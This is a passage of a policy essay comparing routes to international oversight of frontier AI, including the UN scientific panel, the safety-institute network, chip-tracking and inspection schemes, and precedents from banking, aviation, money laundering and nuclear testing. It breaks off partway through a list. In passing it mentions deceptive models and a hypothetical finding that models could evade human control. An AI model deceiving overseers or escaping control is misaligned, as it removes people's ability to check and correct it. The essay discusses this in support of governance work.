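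This seems a better compromise than the IPCC's procedure or the one the UN adopted, at least for a panel meant to lead to a treaty. It would give governments some responsibility for the text without letting a single objector hold it up. The risk is that twenty-seven governments vote to remove an accurate but embarrassing finding. The General Assembly chose individual experts instead of a council of states, which protects the panel's independence but gives up most of the political benefit of making governments share responsibility for the text.

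### Objections to beginning here

Accascina, a former UN development official, argues that the UN studies what AI does to societies but has no presence where companies build it. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, but the British and American institutes test models under voluntary agreements. He fears that arrangements between a few governments and companies will become permanent before anyone builds an alternative.

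This criticism is right about access. The panel does study the technology itself, discussing deceptive models and faulty tests at some length, but it has to rely on what others publish. Accascina proposes a modest remedy in which the UN would set up a small evaluation unit, using assets such as its International Computing Center, and invite companies to extend to it the agreements they already have with the British and American governments. That would give the panel better evidence without a new agency or a treaty. Companies would have to consent, though, and he concedes that the United States and China show little interest in opening their laboratories.

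Another worry is that consensus slows findings down. So far, politics has caused more of the delay than science has. About twenty-one months passed between the decision to create the panel and its first report, but the members finished that report within five months of their appointment. They are also free to disagree with individual points.

The need for consensus is more likely to limit the content of the panel's report. Ressa said members included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report hard to dismiss, but it can leave out early signs of a new danger because scientists don't yet agree on them. Morse and colleagues suggest that the experts include every credible position, which would let readers see a minority's warning without mistaking it for the general view.

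Even an annual report may be too slow. The panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The next report is due for the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If the trend holds for the ten months until then, systems will be able to handle tasks about three to six times as long. The panel can publish briefs between reports, and its usefulness as a source of warnings will depend largely on whether it does so when a new capability appears.

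The US government rejects the whole process, which is the hardest objection to answer. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. Six months later the United States demanded a vote on the panel's members and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, and only Paraguay voted with the United States.

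That vote shows that the panel can exist without the US government's support, and two of its members are American. But the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, by the panel's figures, and its government can discourage companies from sharing data or refuse any treaty that follows. China supports the panel but wants it to treat capacity-building as a core issue, so its support doesn't imply agreement about dangerous systems. The US government's separate talks with China suggest that it objects more to the UN as a forum than to discussing AI risk. The two governments could draw on the panel's findings in those talks, but they aren't obliged to.

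### The missing trigger

At the launch of the first report, Secretary-General Guterres said that the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action" (United Nations, 2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in November he asked governments to use the two bodies to agree on common baselines and ways to verify risks. These are requests to governments, and neither sets a condition for starting the next stage.

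The UN General Assembly's resolution comes closest to setting a trigger, in the form of a scheduled review. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue on their present terms. They could then begin work on a stronger body, but the resolution would equally allow them to renew the panel and the Dialogue or let them lapse.

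The resolution would not oblige governments to meet, answer the panel's report or open negotiations, even if the panel found next year that several models could evade human control. The Assembly could change this without giving the scientists any power over policy. For example, it could promise to hold a special session within sixty days whenever two-thirds of the panel's members judged that a danger specified in advance had emerged.

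## Starting with a network of national AI safety institutes

National AI safety institutes run their own tests, sometimes on models that companies have not yet released, whereas the UN panel summarises what others have found. A plan that begins with the institutes would therefore begin with bodies that work more directly with the technology. Ten such bodies already meet as a network. It is less clear how a group of testers would become an organisation that sets rules and checks whether companies follow them.

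In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed five phases, from first tests to trial data-centre audits. He expects existing structures to "generate their own internal incentives" for governments to close loopholes and align their rules, and sets no triggers for the phases. By December 2026, governments had completed most of the first phase and part of the second, and had made a tentative start on the third. They had not begun the fourth or fifth internationally.

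### The first tests

Phase one needs skilled testers, tests for dangerous abilities and access to new models. It should produce evidence of how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or break into a computer network. Belfield expected the institutes to share this evidence at least confidentially with partner governments, and probably in edited form with the public. The plan would then advance as the institutes discovered where their methods conflicted, and as governments and companies learned whether the tests were worthwhile.

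CAISI, the American institute, announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than forty evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards, which makes it easier to see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

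Sharing the results has gone less well. The American institute has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and in August members of Congress began asking why. Secret results may be useful to the US government, but they do little to persuade other governments of a common danger.

### The network and its record

Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 (*Mission Statement*, 2024). Belfield had also expected Germany and Italy to join, as both took part in the Seoul agreement that May. Twenty months after the launch, the network had the same ten members. The founders described their institutes as "technical organisations", and their four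 priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion (ANSA, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes makes debut*, 2024), and did not include making rules.

Its early work included three joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, testers covered ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The third, in July 2025, dealt with AI agents, especially cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information.

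Phase two depends on work like this, because two governments can't easily enforce a common limit if their institutes get different scores from the same model. But the first exercise used a model that was already public, which testers can examine without permission, so it didn't show whether several governments could jointly examine one that a company had not released.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the members renamed the network, dropping the word "safety", and made Britain its coordinator. The British government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change of focus to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development".

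The two best-known members had already dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department said CAISI would represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In October 2026 the center took its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

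Both institutes kept testing models, so their new names matter less than the American institute's new instructions to protect American companies from foreign rules. In Belfield's plan, cooperation between the institutes helps governments align their rules, and these instructions make the American institute an awkward partner for that.

The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, when it completed its first best-practice document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and log what happened. Members next want to agree on how to test agents.

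Belfield suggests that the institutes can create a standard by agreeing on the best steps for testing a particular danger and then applying those steps through domestic regulation. The network has reached some agreement on testing, but regulation is up to legislatures and regulators, and most of the institutes are not regulators.

He also wanted the institutes to exchange confidential information, such as when a company plans to start training a model, and to divide research among themselves. The network's published work is nearly all about methods. Closer cooperation seems to happen between two countries at a time. In October 2026, for example, Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

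### From common methods to common safeguards

In phase three, governments turn the institutes' methods and evidence into shared requirements. For instance, they might agree that once a model reaches a certain level of hacking skill, its developer must protect it against theft by foreign spies. Belfield relied on the AI summits for this, partly because China attended them. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they would try to identify thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They adopted none in Paris, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement.

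A second meeting in Paris came closer to what he had in mind. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration committing them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. In the text, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and recognise the network's role in making results comparable.

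The declaration is progress, but only four of the network's ten members signed it, and neither the United States nor China did. It sets no risk threshold or deadline. It requires compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so companies have nothing to comply with in countries that have no such standards.

Britain is now seeking an agreement through the G20, whose members include both the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027 that would include independent assessment of how well companies manage risks. His government's institute should publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. But the G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation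 as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The British approach also reverses Belfield's order. His agency would harmonise and monitor existing national rules, whereas Britain intends to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A government may have good reasons not to regulate alone, but if every government waits for the others, the network has no national rules to harmonise.

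This weakens one of the incentives that Belfield expected to advance the plan. He thought that governments with strict rules would press others to adopt them, so that no country could undercut the rest. That was plausible in 2024, when the US government required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025. A government that requires little of its own companies has less to lose from being undercut, and so less reason to press others for strict rules. Companies still have an incentive to avoid repeating the same test for ten governments, but this leads to common tests more readily than to common limits.

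### Checking compliance

Phase four starts with inexpensive checks. If a company has promised a certain level of security for its most dangerous models, a monitor can check whether it published the promised policy, then compare that policy with what an institute or auditor found. Remote technical monitoring would come later. This would create an independent record of which companies keep their promises, which could reassure governments that their rivals were not cheating.

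No international body does this for frontier developers. Within the network, the European Commission's AI Office comes closest. It can demand documents, carry out evaluations and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but only for models on the European market. In the United States, leading companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, but the government hasn't said how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press.

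In October, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with strong hacking skills and to keep a registry of serious security incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). The registry would be useful in phase four because a monitor could compare the incidents with what the companies had promised to prevent.

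Data-centre audits, the fifth phase, are still only a proposal. Belfield regards full inspections as a long-term goal and would limit them to the largest clusters, perhaps with checks on randomly chosen chips, so that companies could protect their trade secrets. This phase also depends on his separate proposal for an agreement on advanced chips, which would give chips unique identifiers and built-in security features that make audits much easier.

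### Power, access and membership

Even the first phase is less secure than it looks. The British institute coordinates the network and is the best-funded of its kind, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September 2026. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had been given access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

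Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after seventeen days. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, when asked how long the access would last, said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If the British institute can lose access at another government's request, the network's smaller members can hardly count on it.

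A British law could help by requiring developers to submit a model before selling it in Britain. It would do less about a model that a company used only inside its American laboratories or chose not to offer in Britain. The European Union has more leverage because its market is larger, though it faces the same difficulty with models that never reach customers.

Funding and staffing are uneven too. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that politics will influence its findings. It also raises the question of whether other members can treat American test results as independent.

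Belfield recommended a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, partly to check between meetings whether companies were keeping their promises. The network has a national coordinator instead. This is cheaper and quicker to arrange, but the coordinator is part of a government department, and that government is campaigning for its own AI agreement.

China is the most important country missing from the network. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China more likely than one that included it, because of US-Chinese rivalry, Chinese objections to export controls on chips, and Western fears of espionage. The AI Security Institute has since found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An agency without China would therefore have no authority over developers who are only months behind.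 The institutes can still test those two models because their developers have published them for download, but they could not examine a Chinese model that its developer kept private.

Detailed tests for weapons-related skills can help people who want to misuse AI, so the Canadian institute recommends that evaluators be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive data. A small group of allies can share such material more safely than a large organisation can, which is a good reason to keep the network's membership small. However, a network this small would be a poor global regulator.

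### Should the testers become regulators?

Proposals to expand the network's role differ in how far they go. Belfield sees the network as the foundation of an agency. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) wants to strengthen it and link it to the UN's scientific panel, so that a wider group of countries can help decide what to measure and how. This would give the network a larger scientific role without making it an inspectorate.

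Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the British institute rely less on early access to models, help private testing companies become trusted providers, and take on research in areas such as verification technology. They think it could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it, but they warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks.

One reason to keep the network technical is that companies currently cooperate by choice. A developer that gives an institute a model without safeguards takes less of a risk if the institute can only report what it finds. If a bad result could stop a product launch, the developer's lawyers might allow only the access that the law required. Another reason is that a network that openly set out to become a regulator might well lose the United States, which was still a member in July 2026 but had voted against the UN panel's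 appointments five months earlier.

On the other hand, an institute without legal powers may find that a model is dangerous but be unable to stop the company from releasing it. Voluntary access is also fragile, as became clear in September. The case for legal powers is strong, but the testers don't need to hold them. A national regulator could require companies to submit to the tests and act on the results, while the institutes kept working together on methods.

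### The Basel Committee

Bank supervisors have worked in roughly this way for decades, and they offer the most useful precedent for a network whose standards became law. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, called in November 2026 for more international cooperation in testing AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

In June 1974 West German authorities closed Herstatt, a bank that traded heavily in foreign currencies, and banks in other countries lost money they were waiting to receive from it. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich economies created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. In 1975 its members agreed on how to divide responsibility for supervising banks that operated in several countries, and in 1988 on how much capital an international bank must hold to absorb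 losses.

The main requirement was that a bank's capital equal at least 8 percent of its assets, with each type of asset weighted by its risk. Ordinary loans to companies counted in full, so a bank with $100 million of them needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so the same amount required $4 million. The committee could not impose this standard, but its members put it into their national rules, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted it, most of which had no seat on the committee. The committee never became an agency, and its decisions still have no legal force.

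Reaching the agreement did take some pressure. After Latin American governments struggled to repay American banks in the early 1980s, Congress told US regulators to seek stronger capital standards abroad. In January 1987, American and British regulators announced a joint standard of their own. Other countries had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it to do business in New York and London. Japan, whose banks had relatively little capital, joined the wider agreement the next year.

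Basel also shows the weaknesses of informal standards. The rules allowed banks to treat some risky mortgage securities as fairly safe, and many banks had too little capital when the 2008 financial crisis began. Governments can also delay new standards. The committee planned for the last part of its post-crisis reforms to take effect in January 2022, but Britain has delayed most of it until January 2027.

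The comparison with banking is encouraging about the form of the network, but most AI institutes lack the powers that bank supervisors had. The supervisors who met in Basel could already inspect and discipline banks at home, so they could put much of what they agreed into practice. They could also calculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, whereas AI testers still have trouble reproducing their scores. Access to a large market could be as effective a source of pressure as it was in 1987, but the United States, which used that pressure in banking, is now the leading opponent of common rules for AI.

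If Basel is the better model, governments should prioritize giving national regulators power over developers over turning the network into an agency. The regulators could then inspect companies at home and review each other's work. This would not require a treaty, but other countries would have to trust the United States and China to inspect their own companies. States that fear an AI catastrophe may not accept that, and for them a Basel-style network could only be a step toward international inspection.

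### A privately funded start

Another informal option is an interim institution, which philanthropists would fund until governments were ready to replace it. It could hire quickly and offer better salaries than a government department. It could also include Chinese researchers, whom the network leaves out, without first needing an agreement between the US and China.

Private money has helped international institutions before. Between the world wars, the Rockefeller Foundation paid a large share of the costs of the League of Nations Health Organisation, and the World Health Organization later took over much of that body's work. But a private AI safety institute would have even less power than a public one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those evaluators' access or stop using them. Many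 likely donors also made their money from AI, so the institute would need strict rules to keep them from influencing its findings.

Making sure that governments eventually take over is harder, but donors can encourage it by attaching conditions to their money. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered the IAEA $50 million towards an international reserve of nuclear fuel, on condition that governments contributed another $100 million. Governments met the target in 2009, after the charity extended its deadline, and the fuel arrived in Kazakhstan in 2019. Donors to an interim AI institution could, for example, pay for its first three years and promise further money only if five governments agreed to share the cost and passed laws giving its testers access to new models.

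## Moving from common standards to inspection

Governments can adopt a safety standard and still refuse to let outsiders check whether they follow it. Inspectors who may catch a country cheating may also learn its secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but still has no inspectors. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug companies lobbied against adding them in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets. The US government rejected the draft inspection protocol in 2001.

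AI developers have even more to hide. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has most of the product, and governments increasingly treat the leading models as military assets. Plans that end in inspection therefore need to explain why a government would open its data centres, and they differ mainly in when it would agree.

### An informal body that hardens

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) advise governments to start with an informal forum that issues non-binding guidelines and standards, and to consider binding rules once they have more expertise and agree on more. They first published this plan in 2018. They weigh six trade-offs between formal and informal bodies. Some favour a strong organisation, since breaches of AI rules will be hard to detect and one country's lax policy can hurt others. Others favour an informal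 one, since governments guard information about powerful technologies, disagree about what to regulate, and can conclude an informal agreement much faster. Erdélyi and Goldsmith do not specify how much agreement would be enough to consider binding rules.

One of their examples of hardening is GATT, the 1947 trade agreement that gave way to the World Trade Organization in 1995. Under GATT, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that veto. Decades of practice at cooperating probably helped, but so did American pressure. In the 1980s the United States was increasingly punishing trading partners based on its own verdicts, and many of them preferred an international tribunal. Hardening can also be reversed. Since December 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body, because the United States blocks the appointment of its judges. A losing government can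 therefore stall a ruling by appealing.

The 2020 version of the plan suggests that an existing body such as the Global Partnership on AI, a French and Canadian initiative, could take on the role. That partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024 but did not gain any power to inspect.

### A treaty that phases in its powers

Christoph (2024), in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, asks governments to agree on a treaty at the start. IAIGO, an organisation under the UN, would take five to seven years to reach full strength. In the first two years, states would negotiate its charter treaty, which would provide for monitoring and ban unauthorised development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across many kinds of intellectual work.

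Over the next two or three years, IAIGO would run four pilots. It would work with the large cloud companies to track computing power in North America and the EU, coordinate safety research among three laboratories, share technology with countries in sub-Saharan Africa, and rehearse emergencies. Independent auditors would judge the results, and IAIGO would use them to guide how it extends tracking to all members.

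In this plan, states grant the organisation its powers in the first treaty, and its capacity grows over time. That avoids a second negotiation over inspection, but it puts the hardest bargain into the first 18 to 24 months, before anyone has seen the tools work. The political climate makes that bargain harder. US policy has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements, according to *International AI Institutions*, and Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) observes that treaties were easier to win when states founded ICAO at the end of the Second World War.

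The pilots are also a weak trigger. Christoph requires the tracking system to keep false alarms below a threshold but doesn't say what the threshold is. Tracking willing cloud companies in friendly countries is a poor test of whether inspectors could find a data centre that a government had hidden. Once fully operational, IAIGO is supposed to detect every unauthorised AGI project, but nobody could measure this because undetected projects would not appear in the figures.

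Its definition of AGI would make inspectors' work harder, because they would spend much of their time on models that nobody considers AGI. One threshold is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 9 × 10²² operations. Belfield puts GPT-4, a model from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 200 times the threshold.

A framework convention, such as the one Singapore has proposed for AI, would spread bargaining over a longer period by leaving matters such as inspection to later protocols. The Council of Europe has a framework convention on AI, human rights and democracy, opened for signature in September 2024. Members must report on how they apply it, but the convention does not provide for international inspectors. Members also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

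Each protocol binds only the states that ratify it, so a government with something to hide can join the convention and skip the inspections. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention is a fairly close precedent. Governments adopted it in 2003. In 2012 they added a protocol on smuggling that requires members to put unique codes on cigarette packets to make them traceable. The protocol took effect in 2018, fifteen years after the convention was adopted, and most members of the convention have not joined it.

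### Certifying whole countries

A government might accept checks without a new treaty if refusing them meant losing enough trade. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had put the common standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would license frontier models, their developers and large data centres, and would deal with the companies directly, so foreign assessors would see fewer secrets. Participating states would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips to them.

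In the stronger version, a country could keep its own certificate only if its laws contained these trade restrictions. Punishing a rule-breaker usually burdens the governments that do it, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Here the restrictions would apply by default, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid them.

The pressure to join depends on how many countries take part. Suppose a country makes $2 billion a year in profit from AI exports, and meeting the standards and admitting assessors would cost it $1 billion a year. If certified countries buy a quarter of those exports, staying out costs it $500 million, so it has no commercial reason to join. If they buy three-quarters, staying out costs $1.5 billion, which is more than the cost of joining. Each new member therefore makes joining more attractive to the next. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a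 key state left, others could follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none.

Enforcement at the border would be difficult. A customs officer can't see whether a manufacturer used an uncertified model to design a car, and Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. A bigger problem is that a country that refused American AI would hurt American companies but also give up many of the best models. The scheme would therefore put much more pressure on small AI exporters than on the United States, which has the most frontier developers. It also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect progress to be slower.

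### Access to chips as the reward

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement uses similar pressure but concentrates on a product that governments can control more easily. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, and a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries dominate their production. The chips also go out of date so quickly that stockpiling them gives only brief protection. The agreement has four phases:

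1. Companies report transfers of these chips to a registry, and each chip gets a unique identifier. Belfield thinks that reports from six companies would be enough to start: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Each holder takes responsibility for its chips until it passes them on, which creates a chain of custody, and auditors make random physical checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features. Some would confirm a chip's location, while others would limit how many chips can work together or disable a chip that lacks regular authorisation.
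4. Members refuse large quantities of chips to any state that does not comply with the safeguards of the proposed International AI Agency, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts nuclear exports to states without IAEA safeguards.

Random checks can be effective because a frontier training run needs so many chips. If a company has diverted 5 percent of its chips, auditors who try to locate 100 randomly chosen chips have a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has diverted 1 percent, they need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

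To check the chip's location, a trusted server sends it a coded question and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within two milliseconds is at most about 200 kilometres from the server, provided that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key.

The first three phases apply mainly to companies in countries that already enforce export controls. A government outside this group does not have to choose between accepting checks and losing its chip supply until the fourth phase. This order is sensible because the suppliers can test the tools at home before using access to chips as leverage. Belfield accepts that the plan would encourage smuggling and domestic chipmaking, and that excluded countries might resent it as unfair.

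He also expected the United States to keep its strict controls on China. But in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. A country that can buy good chips has less reason to accept inspectors. The agreement is also unlikely to open American data centres to inspectors. Taiwan makes most of the chips and a Dutch company makes the machines that print them, but the Taiwanese and Dutch governments rely on American military support and would hesitate to cut off American buyers.

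### Which checks are ready

A government willing to exchange inspections with a rival still needs to know that its inspectors would detect violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten verification methods by whose cooperation they require.

| Cooperation needed | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| None from the suspected state | Satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, power use, customs data, financial records | Governments already use them for other purposes |
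| Consent of the suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Familiar from arms control, but new to AI |
| Rules for chipmakers | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden uses | Need more research and testing |

Research in 2025 and 2026 has broadly kept this ranking. Finding a large data centre and counting its chips relies on established techniques. Tools that could reveal what the chips are computing without exposing the owner's secrets remain largely unproven against a state trying to cheat. The 2025 proposal for an agreement against superintelligence still calls for research and pilots before a wide treaty depends on these tools.

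The inspection methods that are ready don't match the standards governments have been writing. An inspector can measure a building's electricity supply and count its racks. To find out whether the owner has broken a limit on training, the inspector would probably also need chips that keep activity logs, according to Wasil and colleagues. Most of the common standards so far concern how companies test their models, and checking those would require access to a developer's staff and records. Governments could probably verify a cap on the size of data centres well before a standard for safety tests, although the institutes are working on the tests.

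The readiness of verification tools can be a trigger for the next stage, because states are more likely to accept rules that they can reliably verify. A plan could define readiness with a fixed test. For example, two governments could each hide ten mock violations in their own data centres, and promise to open talks on a binding limit once each side's inspectors had found at least nine of the other's ten. Without a pass mark agreed in advance, a reluctant government can always claim that the tools need more work.

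### Civil aviation: fifty years from standards to audits

ICAO, often cited as a model for certifying countries, adopted its first standards in 1948. The Chicago Convention required members to recognise each other's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these met the minimum standards, but for decades ICAO had no regular way to check whether they did.

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to assess whether foreign governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. It made the programme official in 1992 and began publishing the results in 1994. If a country fails, the FAA can bar its airlines from the United States. ICAO started its own assessments in the mid-1990s, but these were voluntary and confidential. In 1998 its members agreed to compulsory audits,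 which began in January 1999. In 2006 aviation chiefs agreed that the results should be public.

Governments accepted the audits largely because their airlines could lose access to American airports, and they preferred an international audit to being judged by the United States alone. The standards also mattered, because the FAA could assess other countries against them. But the standards had existed for more than forty years before anyone used them this way, so the case is weak evidence that standards lead to inspection by themselves. The audits also put few secrets at risk, because ICAO was examining how governments supervised airlines.

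This suggests that one large market could speed up AI inspection by assessing foreign regulators unilaterally. The European Union is the most likely candidate. If it did so, other governments might prefer an international body to European assessors.

### Money laundering: from peer review to blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) moved much faster. The G7 founded it in 1989 to combat money laundering, and it published forty recommendations in 1990. Within about two years, its members began sending teams to review each other's laws and practices. It had only sixteen founding members, mostly rich countries that shared the same goal, and the reviewers did not need to enter military sites.

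FATF then put pressure on members that fell short. In September 1996 it warned banks to take care over transactions with Turkey, which had no law against money laundering, and Turkey passed one that November. In 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria for allowing anonymous savings accounts, and Austria agreed to abolish them.

In June 2000 FATF named fifteen non-member jurisdictions as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel and the Cayman Islands. Banks had reason to be suspicious of business from these places, and four of the fifteen reformed enough to leave the list within about a year. FATF eventually listed twenty-three jurisdictions, the last of which left the list in October 2006. It still publishes a "black" and a "grey" list, and its assessors now use eleven outcomes to examine whether a country's laws work in practice.

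FATF's members accepted checks because they had founded the group and wanted to remain in good standing. Outsiders accepted them to keep their access to foreign banks, although they'd had no say in the rules. FATF achieved this without a treaty, which makes it the best historical support for Trager and colleagues' scheme. Its record with powerful states is less encouraging. A 2016 review found that the United States did too little to identify the real owners of companies, but FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law to address the problem in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the reporting rules.

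### The nuclear test ban: checks designed before the rule

Experts started work on monitoring nuclear tests long before governments agreed to a complete ban. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to design a worldwide network that would detect underground explosions from their seismic waves. The group held large trials in 1984 and 1991, before negotiations on a comprehensive treaty began in January 1994, and started a third trial in 1995.

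The experts' preparation helped negotiators finish the test ban treaty in about two and a half years, but it had not been enough to start the talks. By 1994 the Cold War was over, and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The nuclear powers also wanted other countries to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Those countries agreed to do so in 1995, in return for promises that included a test ban by 1996.

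An earlier agreement better supports using readiness as a trigger. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for sixteen years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. They agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. Better relations under Gorbachev made the joint measurements possible, so the measurements were only part of the reason the treaty took effect.

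The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996 but is still not in force because it requires ratification by forty-four named states, and several, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, when opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

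A preparatory commission has nevertheless built about 300 of the 337 planned monitoring facilities, and the network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. States have accepted the sensors because they record only vibrations, sounds and traces of radioactivity, and because every signatory can use the data to watch the others. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect.

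Like the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, an AI agreement could have a preparatory body that began tracking chips and trying out inspections as soon as states signed. But it should not copy that treaty's rule that forty-four named states must ratify before it takes effect. If it instead required ratification by the United States, China and any ten other countries, it would still need the two governments that are hardest to persuade, but no country without frontier developers could hold it up.

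## Joint AI development first or international oversight first

Inspecting frontier AI requires the consent of the United States and China, and neither has given it. Some authors therefore propose that a group of governments first build frontier AI together and then bargain with its rivals. Others think governments should agree on limits before pooling their chips and money, or that they can achieve neither without the other.

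### An allied project that negotiates with rivals last

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies to train frontier models. He expects that, if past trends continue, a single training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster about ten times as much. The partners would share these costs, and the United States would secure things it can't easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contribute money and get limited access while the United States leads. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

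The project has five phases:

1. Governments agree on the structure, funding and location of a pilot. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since companies will already have ordered the current one.
2. The project builds a cluster and trains a frontier model, with careful risk assessment and testing throughout. Users in member countries get access to the model.
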